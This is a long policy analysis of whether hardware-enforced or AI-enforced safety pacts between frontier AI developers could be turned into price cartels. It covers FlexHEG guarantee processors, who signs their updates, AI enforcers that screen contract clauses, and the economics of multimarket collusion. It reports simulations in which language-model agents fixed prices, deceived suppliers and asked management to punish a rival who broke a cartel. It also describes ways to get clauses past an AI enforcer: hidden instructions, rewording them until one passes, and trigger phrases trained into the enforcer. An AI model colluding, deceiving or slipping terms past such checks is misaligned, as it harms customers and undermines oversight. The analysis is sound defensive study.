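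The RAND report also covers a mechanism called *fixed set*, which limits how many chips can work together in one cluster. This may suit a safety pact better, because a limit on cluster size could restrict training with little effect on sales. Training a large model usually takes many chips that constantly exchange data, whereas a firm can serve its users from many separate small clusters. Some training could still avoid the limit, because developers also train models by having them practise on tasks. Much of that work is generating answers, which firms can spread over many clusters, as they can when serving users.

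Offline licensing was still a proposal for AI chips in 2026, but it may not require new chips. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) suggests that changing a chip's firmware, its lowest-level code, could make the chip require occasional authorisation. Many chips accept only firmware that the manufacturer has signed. However, an attacker can install altered firmware and disturb the voltage as the chip checks the signature, and a chip without protection against this may accept the firmware.

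The chip maker would therefore have to cooperate, but it shouldn't issue the licences. Customers who run out of licensed work might buy more chips, so the maker could profit from setting L too low.

### A second processor that monitors the first

The most ambitious design is *flexible hardware-enabled guarantees*, or FlexHEG, which Petrie and colleagues describe in a report for ARIA, a British government research agency. Each AI chip would sit in a sealed enclosure with a second chip, the *guarantee processor*, through which all data and instructions would pass. Tampering with the enclosure would erase the secret keys and could also permanently disable the AI chip by blowing microscopic fuses.

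The guarantee processor attaches a signed receipt to each intermediate result, recording how much computing went into it. If three groups of chips contribute 4, 3 and 2 × 10²⁶ operations to a model, the processors add the receipts to get 9 × 10²⁶, and can then report only that the model took "less than 10²⁷ operations". They can also block any step that would take the total over the cap. Because the receipts follow the model, the cap can count training and ignore serving customers, which a simple licence can't do. Petrie and colleagues mention the unsolved problem that a firm might smuggle in computing through material it describes as training data.

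The same equipment could enforce most market terms. It could count the operations used to serve customers as easily as those used for training. It could also enforce a division of territories. The proposal includes *controlled deployment*, in which a model runs only on approved chips, and a way to check where those chips are. To check a chip's location, a trusted computer sends it a message and times the reply. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds can be at most 1,000 kilometres away. The owner can delay the reply but can't make the signal travel faster. Governments could use this check to catch smugglers, and two firms could use it to keep A's models on chips in Europe and B's on chips in Asia.

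A minimum price would be harder to enforce, because the chip doesn't detect what customers pay. Petrie and colleagues concede that the device can't determine who benefits from a computation or what people do with the result. A search for flaws in a computer system looks the same whether someone wants to repair them or exploit them. Similarly, the chip can't determine whether a firm has reduced its service to avoid a danger or to create a shortage.

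FlexHEG is also the least mature option. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) calls the modules "conceptual" and recommends working on offline licensing and fixed set at the same time. Petrie and Aarne estimate that redesigning the leading chips would take 1 to 4 years, and that the older generation would remain useful for frontier work for another 2.7 to 3.9 years. Even if a manufacturer had started when their report came out in April 2025, the new chips would replace the older ones in frontier work only between late 2028 and early 2033. Adding a guarantee processor to existing servers, perhaps in place of the network card, would be faster, but the resulting hardware would be easier to attack.

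### Why the rules have to change

Suppose that better training methods cut the computing needed for a given ability to a third each year. After t years, a cap of 10²⁷ operations would allow a model that would have needed

3ᵗ × 10²⁷

operations when the firms signed. The cap would become twice as loose in less than eight months. Programmers also find security flaws after release, and nobody can repair code that nobody can change.

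FlexHEG allows updates to keep its rules current. The guarantee processor could, for example, require an update every three months and block the AI chip if it didn't arrive. But whoever signs the updates could also use them to introduce function creep. A single update could turn a training cap into an output cap by changing "operations used in training" to "operations".

David Dalrymple, who devised FlexHEG, wanted each set of rules to restrict later ones so that, for example, no update could add surveillance. Petrie and colleagues, who include Dalrymple, now think this is "most likely not feasible" in early versions. It would require a formal language for writing rules, exact definitions of terms such as "backdoor", and a bottom layer of firmware that nobody could ever change. That firmware would therefore have to be correct from the start. They add that the people who set the rules might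 decline to restrict their own later choices.

"Market term" would be no easier to define than "backdoor", but a purpose-limited device could handle most updates without a definition. Like the contract templates, its permanent code could accept only numbers within fixed ranges, taken from a signed table that has no row for serving customers. An ordinary update could then loosen or tighten the training cap but couldn't add a sales quota.

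Someone would still have to repair the code, and a repair could introduce any rule. Petrie and Aarne suggest that different kinds of updates could require approval from different people. Repairs should require the strictest approval, even though they look like routine maintenance.

### Who approves an update

The usual safeguard is to require several signatures, which protects each signer from the others. The table shows how four ways of controlling updates would work in a pact between two firms.

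| Control | A change that only one firm wants | A change that both firms want | An urgent repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both firms must sign | Blocked | Goes through | Either firm can block it |
| Both firms must sign, and a public authority can veto | Blocked | Blocked if the authority recognises the problem and acts | Either firm or the authority can block it |
| Both firms must sign, and the change takes effect 60 days after publication | Blocked | Goes through unless someone with legal power intervenes | Arrives 60 days late |
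| Rules expire after six months unless both firms renew them | Neither firm can renew alone | Both renew | Expiry doesn't provide one |

Only the veto can directly stop a change that both firms want. A delay gives buyers and competition authorities time to object, but it helps only if they can understand the update and have the power to stop it. They could easily read a table of numbers but would need an expert to understand a code repair. Publishing a repair in advance also shows attackers the flaw, so an emergency repair could take effect at once and expire after 30 days unless it passed the full procedure. This would limit the damage from a disguised market term, though buyers could still overpay for a month.

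A single authority might be slow, or a government might press it to favour national firms. An alternative is to have n signers and require any k of them to approve. If m of the signers are firms, they can't pass a change alone as long as k is greater than m. The outsiders can pass a repair without the firms if k is no greater than n − m. Both conditions hold when

m < k ≤ n − m

With two firms and three outside bodies, k, the number of parties that must approve a change, has to be 3. The firms then need to persuade only one outsider, which is weak protection. With five outside bodies and k = 5, the firms would need to persuade three, and the outsiders could still make repairs on their own if they all agreed. Firms may refuse to join a pact that outsiders can tighten without their consent, so the outsiders might be allowed to repair code and loosen limits but not to add new ones.

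The choice of outsiders matters more than their number. Petrie and colleagues propose signatures from several major states. These states might well refuse a plan to overcharge their own citizens, but a state whose firms sell mostly abroad might approve overcharging foreign customers. A competition authority from a country that mainly buys AI services would have a stronger reason to object.

### What happens when a rule expires

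Expiry prevents a forgotten rule from lasting forever, but if the chips then stop working until a new update arrives, anyone whose signature is essential can threaten to shut them all down. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) describes a worse case, in which one signer finds a way around the device on its own chips and then disables everyone else's by refusing to sign updates. Letting any single signer extend the old rules would prevent this, but one firm could then prolong a restriction that the others wanted to end.

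Petrie and colleagues also suggest a *baseline ruleset*, which they compare to a bill of rights. Chips whose licence or rules had expired would fall back on it and could still do some work, such as running small clusters or serving specific approved models. They designed it to protect chip owners, but it could protect buyers too. If every chip could always serve models that had passed their tests, no update could make the device ration those models. The firms could still promise each other to serve fewer people, but the device wouldn't punish either of them for breaking that promise.

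This protection is risky because it is permanent. An approved model may turn out to be dangerous years later, and it would be hard to make owners install a correction to the baseline. The protection also doesn't help buyers who want a better model that the rules are holding back. A compromise would be for approval to last, say, two years. A public authority could withdraw it sooner for a specific model that proved dangerous.

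### The abuse that FlexHEG's designers had in mind

Petrie and colleagues acknowledge that a worldwide system for controlling computing would have "significant potential for abuse". They worry mainly about governments. Whoever set the rules could easily gain great power over what people do with their chips, and one state might use the system for its own political ends. Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse similarly warn of regulatory overreach and control by a single party. Both works recommend requiring several states to approve each rule and publishing the design so that anyone can inspect it for backdoors.

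The other safeguard that Petrie and colleagues propose is to leave out enforcement. Chips would only prove claims about the computations they run, which would give states no new power to coerce anyone. The chips might also allow *binding commitments*, in which an owner places its own chips under a rule that it can't cancel for a fixed time. Rivals could make matching commitments and renew them before they expired, without any outside rule-maker.

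That arrangement protects well against governments but very little against cartels. Firms A and B could each commit a quarter of their chips to stay idle until June, and the chips would prove to each firm that the other had complied. Even without commitments, the proofs would let cartel members monitor one another's output. A purpose-limited device must therefore require an outsider's signature even on rules that firms impose on themselves, and must restrict which claims its chips will prove. Requiring the signature gives the outsider some power, but much less if the outsider can only reject proposed rules and can't write them.

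### Chip makers, Beijing and the Chip Security Act

In August 2025, Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber, argued that chips should have no kill switches or backdoors, because hackers and hostile governments would exploit them. He cited the Clipper chip, an American encryption device from the 1990s that gave the government a way to read messages and had security flaws. An open design would address the objection to secret access, but not the objection that licences and forced updates create a single point of attack. Anyone who stole the signing keys could issue false rules, and an attack on the issuer could stop chips in many countries.

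Rival states have their own reasons for suspicion. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues consider verification a promising area for joint work, but warn that a partner could plant backdoors in shared infrastructure (*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, 2025). In July 2025, Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia to explain possible backdoors in a chip it sold in China. China also objects to the chip controls now before the US Congress, which it has called a threat to global supply chains (Chow, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, 2026).

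One of those measures, the Chip Security Act, would require companies to keep track of advanced AI chips after export. Faisal (2026) reports in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that on 3 December 2026 the chair of the Senate Banking Committee agreed to attach the Act and two other chip bills to the annual defence bill. This was the last approval the plan needed, but Congress still had to pass the defence bill.

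The Chip Security Act is much narrower than any of the devices described above. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the version that a House committee passed in March, which gives the Commerce Department up to a year to require a mechanism that shows whether someone has illegally diverted a chip. That mechanism could be software, firmware, hardware or just periodic inspections. The act covers chips that companies export or move within foreign countries, so it would not apply to chips that American developers run in the United States. It also doesn't require chips to limit the work they do.

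The Semiconductor Industry Association objected even to this, calling the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Nvidia belongs to the association, but Representative Bill Foster, a sponsor of the act, says Nvidia staff told him privately that they could do the tracking, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

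On 30 November, Nvidia announced that cloud companies outside the United States that rent out its chips will have to use Fleet Intelligence, its tool for proving where each chip is. Stanciuc (2026), in *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’*, reports that the tool already covers more than 100,000 chips and supplies records for government audits. It estimates location partly from communication delays (EconoTimes, *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations*, 2026).

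Nvidia has accepted location checks for some of its customers, but these checks don't limit how much the chips compute. Two American developers that wanted their chips to enforce a training cap would still have to persuade a chip maker to build the mechanism. They would also need an agreement that stopped the chip maker from changing it unilaterally, since the maker signs the firmware.

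## Using an AI system to refuse market terms

Suppose two developers learn that a new kind of model sometimes tries to copy itself to outside servers, and they want to promise to warn each other within a day of each attempt. A device with fixed templates would refuse the promise until someone wrote a template for it. An AI enforcer could read the clause, recognise it as a form of accident reporting and accept it the same day.

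The AI system would also have to recognise clauses like this: "Neither party may serve more than 10,000 users for each reviewer in the joint incident team." The clause sounds responsible, but it can cap output because the firms run the team together and it grows only when both agree. If they stop at 400 reviewers, neither can serve more than 4 million users. A filter that searched for words such as "price" or "quota" would miss this, but a careful reader would ask who decides the size of the team.

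### Agents that follow a law or a treaty

In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) worry that AI agents will soon be able to do many things that would be illegal if a person did them. They want developers to design agents that serve their users loyally but refuse to break the law. Such an agent would have a general motivation to obey the law, so nobody would have to program each law into it. If two rivals asked it to enforce a minimum price, it should refuse, because price fixing is illegal.

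Clauses that mix safety and market terms are harder to judge. American courts have not settled whether rivals may agree to delay a release for safety reasons, so a cautious law-following agent might refuse the pact that the device exists to enforce. The agent would also need to know which country's law applied.

Maas and Olasunkanmi (2025), in *Treaty-Following AI*, adapt the idea to agreements between states. Their agent follows its government's instructions except where these would violate one designated treaty. This is closer to what a purpose-limited device needs, because the designated text could be the permitted-terms list together with the reasons for each entry. They sketch how a model that reasons in writing could apply such a text:

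1. It looks for ways in which the goal or the planned action might violate the text.
2. It finds the relevant provision and works through the plausible readings of it.
3. If the text is unclear, it consults other sources, such as the rulings of an agreed arbitrator.
4. It estimates how likely a breach is and compares this with a level of risk that the parties have agreed to accept.
5. It refuses if the risk is too high, and otherwise goes ahead.

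A treaty-following agent acts unless it finds a problem, so it would enforce the clause about reviewers if it overlooked who controls the incident team. An AI enforcer would have to reverse that default and refuse every clause unless it can match the clause to an entry on the list and explain why the firms couldn't use it to raise prices. It would then refuse some good clauses that it didn't understand, but the firms could take those to a person.

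The firms and the public also need to know that the enforcer is running the agreed model with the agreed instructions. Maas and Olasunkanmi suggest publishing the instructions, and a secure enclave could prove which ones are in use. But the enclave can't prove how the model will behave, and a model may behave well in tests and differently afterwards. Hernandez Delgado (2025), in *The Law-Following AI Framework*, argues that alignment research undermines the assumption that developers can durably build legal compliance into an agent. Maas and Olasunkanmi accept that their proposal depends on further progress on this problem.

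### An enforcer that forgets what it read

An AI enforcer would have to read confidential test reports to decide whether a laboratory's testing was "adequate". The laboratory might reasonably fear that the enforcer would reveal something to its rival or use the reports again in a later dispute.

In *Conditional Recall*, Schlegel and Sun (2025) study what agents could achieve if they could prove they had forgotten something. They imagine a pill that erases chosen memories, and point out that an AI agent in an enclave could do much the same. The enclave loads the secret data, runs the agent, releases only the agreed answer and deletes the rest. Outsiders can check beforehand that its code does this.

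Their main example is a paradox that the economist Kenneth Arrow described. A buyer of information wants to inspect it before paying, but after inspecting it has no reason to pay. If the buyer's agent provably forgets whatever the buyer declines to buy, the two can trade. Laboratories could similarly let an agent use the details of a near miss to make one decision, without giving each other a permanent copy.

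Schlegel and Sun prove what forgetting could do in theory and run no experiments. They acknowledge that attackers have extracted secrets from enclaves by watching their timing and memory use. Enclaves add fairly little computing overhead, though. Schlegel and Sun cite a test in which the secure mode of Nvidia's Hopper chips slowed language models by no more than 7 per cent.

However, forgetting can hurt buyers. In one of Schlegel and Sun's examples, a shop sells the same product to the same customer on two days. The most the customer would pay is equally likely to be any amount from 0 to 1, and is the same on both days. If the shop remembers whether the customer bought on the first day, it can charge more on the second. The customer expects this and is less willing to buy on the first day, so the shop has to start with a low price of 0.30 and earns 0.45 on average over the two days. If the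 shop provably forgets, it charges 0.50 on both days and earns 0.50 on average. These figures imply that the customer's average gain falls from 0.325 to 0.25, so the customer loses more than the shop gains. In another example, an established company uses forgetting to keep a newcomer out of its market. An agent that forgets therefore needs the same limits on its purpose as any other commitment device.

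The three proposals demand different things of the model.

| Proposal | What the agent promises | What the model must do reliably |
|---|---|---|
| Law-following AI | To refuse illegal acts | Know which law applies, predict how a court would read it, and refuse even when its users object |
| Treaty-following AI | To refuse acts that violate one designated text | Interpret the text, estimate the chance of a breach, and behave the same way when nobody is testing it |
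| Conditional recall | To use information once and forget it | Judge the information correctly and reveal nothing beyond the agreed answer |

Forgetting also conflicts with supervision. An enforcer that forgot everything could not detect that two firms had submitted the same price clause nine times in slightly different words. The enforcer should forget the laboratories' technical secrets, but the device should keep a separate record of the clauses and decisions.

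### How well models read legal text

Models have been able to sort contract clauses for some time. CUAD, a dataset released in 2021, contains 510 commercial contracts in which lawyers labelled 41 kinds of clause, including exclusivity and price restrictions. But the people who wrote those contracts had no reason to disguise a price restriction, whereas someone hiding a market term in a safety device has one. The enforcer therefore needs skills closer to those of a lawyer looking for a loophole.

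Maas and Olasunkanmi collected evidence on those skills up to 2025, with mixed results. In one experiment, researchers anonymously entered AI-written arguments in the 2025 Jessup competition, an international law contest for students. The judges gave the arguments average to superior marks, with a few nearly perfect scores. They praised the organisation and clarity but found the legal analysis weaker. Another study found that models could not yet reliably discover hidden flaws in legal rules, which is the skill required by the clause about reviewers. Models have improved a great deal since then, so these results are more useful for deciding what to test than for judging current ability.

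Maas and Olasunkanmi describe several other problems that would affect an enforcer. Small changes in wording can change a model's answer. Models also tend to give users the answers they want, and here both users may want "approved". A clause could also contain hidden instructions to the model.

The reasons a model gives for a decision may not be the ones that produced it. The legal scholars Ashley Deeks and Duncan Hollis asked models to identify rules of customary international law, which come from what states do and what they believe the law requires. The models described the correct method and gave plausible answers, but further questioning revealed that they had relied on unsuitable sources, such as reports by charities. A reviewer of an AI enforcer should therefore see the clause itself and not just the enforcer's explanation.

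### Models that set prices

An enforcer also has to act on what it recognises. Experiments in which models run competing firms give some evidence about whether a model would do so, but the evidence is indirect because those models are told to make money and an enforcer would not be.

Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, had two agents set prices repeatedly in a simulated market. Each agent saw both firms' past prices and its own sales. Its instructions were to maximise long-run profit and did not mention cooperating. The agents could communicate only through their prices, and they quickly settled on prices well above the competitive level. The result held in a later test with GPT-5.2, a much more capable model.

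The wording of the instructions made a large difference. When a few lines repeated that the agent should focus on long-run profit, the firms earned nearly as much as a monopolist. When those lines mentioned that a lower price could increase sales, prices were lower, though still above the competitive level. Fish and colleagues also paused some runs and replaced an agent's written reasoning with a passage about avoiding price wars, and the agent then charged more. So even harmless-looking text can change what a model does if it enters the model's reasoning. The enforcer's instructions need to be tested as carefully as the model itself, and the firms shouldn't be able to add their own background material.

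How much firms collude also depends on which model they use. In *Who Leads and Who Collects*, Lee (2026) tested the cheapest model from each of four companies, with little or no reasoning, in a similar market of four firms over 200 rounds. Lee measured how much of the extra profit available to a monopoly the firms captured. They captured 79 per cent when all four used Claude, 72 per cent when all used Gemini and 24 per cent when all used DeepSeek. Firms that used GPT captured none, but only because they charged more than a monopolist would and lost customers. Mixing models from different companies didn't by itself reduce collusion, and mixed markets that included Gemini were more collusive than single-model markets of the models they combined.

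The models in those experiments could not propose a cartel in words. In Vending-Bench Arena, a simulation by the testing company Andon Labs, models run competing vending machines for a simulated year and can email one another, and several have agreed to fix prices.

| Report | Models competing | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 and others | Opus 4.6 formed a price cartel |
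| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 | Fable 5 proposed every cartel, Opus 4.8 accepted some proposals and GPT-5.5 accepted none |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol, Kimi K3 | The models agreed on a minimum price and then broke the agreement |
| September 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol, Grok 4.7 | The models didn't collude, but all three deceived suppliers |

Futurism reported the February result. The June result matters most for an enforcer, because Fable 5 had stated the rule before it considered breaking it. *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (Andon Labs, 2026) quotes the model calling price fixing "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation". Later in the same run, the model considered proposing a price agreement and suggested this could pass as "market stabilization". A firm trying to get a price clause past a reviewer would use much the same phrase.

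That result came from only five runs, so Andon Labs ran 24 more in other business simulations. Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of its 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of its 12. If the two models were equally prone to collude, a gap that large would appear by chance about one time in ten. Fable 5 may also have behaved worse because it had identified the customers as simulated.

*Клод Опус 5 став "безжальним", керуючи торговельним автоматом* (Сизов, 2026) describes a simulation in which the models bought drinks for $1.50 a bottle in July. GPT-5.6 Sol persuaded the others to charge at least $2.15, then charged $2.14 itself. Opus 5's water sales fell to zero overnight. When Opus 5 matched the lower price, Sol complained to the simulated management and demanded a fine or disqualification. Sol was asking an outside authority to enforce a cartel, a request that a purpose-limited device has to refuse. The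 management never intervened, and the agreement did not last. A device that collected the fine might have held the cartel together.

Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) is more encouraging, but it covers only four games between the three models. Behaviour has also changed between versions in the same model family. An enforcer should therefore run a fixed version, and any replacement should need the same outside approval and testing as a change to the device's code.

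### Written bans and automatic fines

If firms do hand decisions to models that are inclined to collude, one remedy is to tell the models not to. Another is to fine them. Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026), in *Institutional AI*, compared the two in a simulated market where two firms each chose how much of two products to make. The firms could collude by dividing the market, with each concentrating on one product. The researchers used three models, GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash, alone and in pairs. They ran the market 90 times under each of three arrangements:

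- The firms simply pursued profit.
- Each firm's instructions also included a written ban on collusion.
- A program watched production for signs of collusion and applied published penalties, which began with a warning and rose to fines and temporary suspension.

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues call the published rules a *governance graph*, which maps the states a firm can be in, such as "warned" or "fined", and what moves it from one to another. Fines took 35, 75 or 100 per cent of a round's profit, with a minimum of $200. Firms could also earn back their good standing.

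| | No rules | Written ban | Published rules with penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs with severe collusion | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |
| Runs with strong or severe collusion | 71.1% | 68.9% | 24.4% |

The written ban made little difference to collusion overall, and pairs of firms that both used GPT-5 Mini colluded more with the ban than without it. The penalties reduced collusion for every model and every pair. The program took action in 81 of the 90 runs, issuing 303 warnings and 427 fines.

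The result supports penalties over instructions, but probably overstates how well penalties work. The program detected collusion partly by measuring how far each firm specialised and how concentrated each market was, and the researchers used the same two measures to score the outcome. Firms that learned to stay below the program's thresholds would look less collusive even if they had found another way to keep prices up. Total profits fell by about 16 per cent, but the fines account for part of that fall. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues acknowledge that firms might game fixed thresholds, and that they haven't tested markets with three or more firms or with open communication.

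A purpose-limited device couldn't copy this system directly, because the program needs production figures and the device should receive no market data. A competition authority could run something like it separately. What the device can borrow is the rule behind the penalties. If p is the chance of detection, S the loss from the penalty and G the gain from colluding, collusion doesn't pay when

pS ≥ G

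The device could apply a similar rule to attempts to submit market terms. Without a fine, a failed attempt costs the firms almost nothing. Suppose an AI enforcer catches 95 per cent of attempts and fines the firms F for each one it catches. If a successful attempt gains them G, they gain G one time in 20 and lose F the other 19 times, so trying doesn't pay if F is at least G/19. For a price agreement worth $190 million, a fine of $10 million would be enough.

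### Screening 1,000 clauses

As an illustration, suppose an AI enforcer screens 1,000 clauses, of which 20 are market terms, and that it catches 95 per cent of the market terms and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the other clauses. A single pair of developers might take decades to write that many clauses, but a device serving a whole industry, with AI agents drafting the agreements, could receive them much sooner.

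| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market terms | 19 | 1 | 20 |
| Other clauses | 49 | 931 | 980 |
| Total | 68 | 932 | 1,000 |

Of the 68 flagged clauses, 19 (28 per cent) are market terms. The enforcer judges each kind of clause correctly 95 per cent of the time, but harmless clauses are so much more common that its false flags outnumber its correct ones. Automatic fines would therefore fall mostly on honest firms. A person should read each flagged clause before anyone pays, which is manageable with 68 clauses.

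One market term gets through, and that figure assumes that firms submit each clause only once. If they can reword a refused clause and try again, and each try has an independent 5 per cent chance of passing, the chance that at least one of n tries succeeds is

1 − 0.95ⁿ

If firms have an independent 5 per cent chance of getting a market term past the model on each try, their chance of succeeding at least once is 14 per cent after three tries, 51 per cent after 14 and over 99 per cent after 100. Real tries aren't independent. A model will often refuse a reworded clause for the same reason as the original, which makes the firms' task harder, but the firms also learn from each refusal, which makes it easier.

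Limiting firms to three versions of a clause helps only if they can't test versions elsewhere, and AI developers are unusually well placed to do that. If the enforcer uses a public model and published instructions, a firm can test thousands of versions on its own copy overnight and submit one that passes. If the enforcer uses one of the firm's own models, the firm could have trained it to approve clauses that contain a certain phrase. An outside body should therefore choose a model that none of the parties made. It could publish the standard the model applies, keep the exact model and instructions confidential, and have independent inspectors check them. This would make the process less open, and a leak would remove the protection.

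The device could also require two different models to approve each clause. If their mistakes were independent, a market term would pass only one time in 400, and firms would need about 277 tries for an even chance of getting one through. The two models would wrongly flag about 96 of the 980 harmless clauses instead of 49. But models trained on similar text are likely to make some of the same mistakes, so the improvement would be smaller.

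Refusals are also useful evidence. At the rates above, a clause that the enforcer has flagged once is a market term 28 per cent of the time. If the firms reword it twice and the enforcer flags it each time, the figure rises to about 99 per cent, again assuming independent mistakes. This isn't proof, because the model could also repeatedly flag an honest clause that it consistently misreads. But someone outside the firms should be able to see that two competitors have submitted a dozen versions of one clause. The log should contain every version, the decision and the model that made it, and the firms shouldn't be able to delete any of it.

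### Adding the model to fixed restrictions

These error rates are too high to rely on an AI enforcer alone to keep market terms out. It is safer to use one as an additional check that can refuse a clause but cannot relax the fixed restrictions on the device's inputs, penalties and numbers, because its mistakes then do much less damage.

Suppose the enforcer mistakenly approves the clause about reviewers. To enforce it, the device would need the number of users each firm serves. The device has no source for that figure and the model can't add one, so the clause has no effect. Enforcing the promise to warn of self-copying models, however, requires only an independent investigator's report that a firm stayed silent about an incident. The device can accept this report without receiving any sales data.

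The fixed restrictions would not stop every market term. For example, a clause could delay releases until a model passes a safety test with a pass mark that no model could reach. It would look like an ordinary release delay, and enforcing it would require only test results, which are safety data. The AI system's reading of the clause matters here because it could compare the pass mark with past results and check whether any model has come close. The clause's effect on competition would also depend on what each firm was about to release, which the AI system may not know. For a new type of clause with that much effect on the market, the AI system's approval should only send the clause to a human reviewer. Clauses that only require warnings or extra tests could take effect at once and be checked by a person later.

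## Side bargains and second devices

Suppose the device works as designed: it enforces a release delay, rejects every clause about prices and receives no market data. Firms A and B can still agree on prices over the phone. The device won't penalize cheating on that agreement, but the firms may have other ways to deter it. Each could threaten to leave the safety pact if the other cheats, which would make the price agreement a *side bargain*, an agreement outside the device that relies on what the device enforces. Or they could write the price agreement into a second device that has no limits on its use.

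### Punishing a price cut by leaving the pact

Take the price agreement on its own first. While it holds, each firm earns a in every period. If A undercuts B, it takes B's customers as well and earns 2a once. B then cuts its own price, and neither firm earns anything afterwards. With δ as the value today of a dollar earned next period, keeping the agreement is worth

a + δa + δ²a + … = a / (1 − δ)

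to A. That is at least 2a when δ is at least 1/2.

Now suppose the safety pact is worth S to each firm in every period, compared with racing. B lets A know that if A ever undercuts, B will leave the pact too. A still has the pact in the period when it undercuts, so it earns 2a + S and then nothing. It keeps the price agreement if

(a + S) / (1 − δ) ≥ 2a + S

which rearranges to

δ ≥ a / (2a + S)

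The threshold is 1/2 with no pact, 1/3 if S = a, and 1/10 if S = 8a. The device enforces only the release delay.

Whether this changes what firms do depends on how fragile their collusion would be without the pact. If A cut its published price, B would respond within days, so δ would be close to 1 and the two firms could collude without the pact. But suppose they sell mainly to companies at privately negotiated prices, a discount goes unnoticed for a year, and there is a 50% chance that by then a new model will have upset the market and ended both agreements. If a dollar next year is worth 90 cents today, δ is 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45. The price agreement then fails on its own but holds if the firms link it to a pact worth a.

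More firms make collusion harder, because a firm that undercuts the others takes more customers. With n equal firms, the threshold is (n − 1)a / (na + S). A pact worth a to each of five firms (S = a) lowers the threshold from 0.80 to 0.67, which is still well above the two-firm figure.

B's threat also has to be believable. Leaving would hurt B as much as A, so if S is 8a, A might reasonably expect B to complain and then stay. B could make a smaller threat, such as suspending the pact for three months. *Sustaining cooperation with joint ventures* suggests that such threats can be credible because what a firm does in one market changes what its rival expects from it in another. A firm that has just been cheated on price may no longer trust its partner's safety promises, so leaving looks prudent. A device that enforces those promises with a deposit removes some of that reason to leave, since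 B then has to trust A only on promises the device can't check.

### Why a well-enforced pact helps a cartel more

Bernheim and Whinston (1990), in *Multimarket Contact and Collusive Behavior*, worked out when meeting in several markets makes it easier for firms to collude. The mechanism is the same as in B's threat, because a firm that cheats in one market loses the profits from collusion in all of them.

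Thomas (1998), in *Multimarket Contact and Imperfect Information*, gives an example of two firms that meet in two markets. In one market, they can collude if δ ≥ 1/2. In the other, they can respond only every other period, so they need δ² ≥ 1/2, or δ ≥ 0.707. If they treat the markets as one, they need only δ + δ² ≥ 1, which holds from about δ = 0.618, because surplus deterrence in the first market makes up for the shortfall in the second. Neubauer (1999), in *Multimarket contact*, calls this surplus "slack enforcement power" and explains that identical firms in identical markets gain nothing from pooling because neither market has any surplus.

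A commitment device can create that surplus. Suppose the firms in the AI race from the earlier payoff table have no device and keep the pact only because a breach would end it. A firm that breaches the pact gains 2 once (5 instead of 3) and loses 2 in every later period (1 instead of 3), so the pact holds only if δ ≥ 1/2. A price agreement with a = 2 requires the same δ. Linking the two agreements doesn't help, because a firm that intended to cheat would cheat on both at once.

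If a device confiscates a large enough deposit from any firm that breaks the pact, no firm is tempted to break it. Firms can then use the threat of ending the pact to support price collusion instead, which lowers the threshold for collusion to 1/3. So the better the device enforces the safety terms, the more of the pact's value is available to support a cartel.

Thomas also shows that linkage can fail when firms can't see each other's prices. Such firms sometimes start needless price wars, and linkage makes each one more expensive. Suppose one period in four brings no customers, and every such period ends both agreements. With S = a and δ = 0.9, the linked agreements are worth about 5.4a to each firm, while keeping the pact and competing on price would be worth 10a. Firms that sell at negotiated prices therefore have good reason to keep the pact out of their price wars, unless they can't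 collude without linking the two agreements.

Spagnolo (1999), in *Multimarket Contact, Concavity and Collusion*, reaches the opposite conclusion. Taxes, managers' pay and difficulties in raising money can all make a firm care more about avoiding a large loss than about making an equally large gain. For such a firm, losing two sources of profit at once hurts more than the two losses would separately, so contact in several markets always helps collusion.

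Studies of real markets mostly find that firms compete less intensely when they meet in more markets, though the size of the effect varies. Eizenberg, Shilian and Blanga (2020), in *Estimating the Strategic Effect of Multi-Market Contact*, review studies of airlines, banks, cement and other industries, and report that most but not all of them find this effect. They also study two firms that lead the Israeli markets in both packaged hummus and instant coffee, and estimate that contact could raise prices and profits by less than one percentage point. Smaller competitors limited what the two leaders could gain. A pact among the few frontier developers might face less competition of this kind.

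Research joint ventures are a closer comparison, since rivals form them for a legitimate purpose. Sovinsky's *Do Research Joint Ventures Serve a Collusive Function?* examines ventures formed between 1986 and 2001. During that period, a policy change affected what firms could gain from colluding but not from sharing research. The working paper of the same title reports that the change reduced the probability of joining by 30 per cent on average. If firms had joined only for the research, it should have made no difference. Seldeslachts and co-authors likewise found that large networks of ventures between direct competitors encourage collusion. Neither result shows that firms threatened to leave a venture over prices, since they may just have used its meetings to collude.

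### Who may leave, and how fast

If neither firm can leave the pact, B has nothing to threaten A with and the threshold returns to 1/2. But exit rights are useful for safety. A limit may turn out to block an urgent repair, or a developer outside the pact may overtake both members with a more dangerous model. Firms may also refuse to sign a pact they can't leave.

A notice period is a compromise. If B has to keep to the pact for n more periods after giving notice, A loses S only after that, and with S = a the condition becomes

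2δ + δⁿ⁺¹ ≥ 1

| Exit rule | Lowest δ that sustains price collusion | Problem for safety |
|---|---|---|
| Leave at once | 0.33 | None, but the pact can also collapse overnight |
| One period's notice | 0.41 | A short delay in escaping a bad limit |
| Two periods' notice | 0.45 | A longer delay |
| Six periods' notice | 0.50 (just under) | Six periods under a limit that may be doing harm |
| No exit | 0.50 | No escape from a bad limit |

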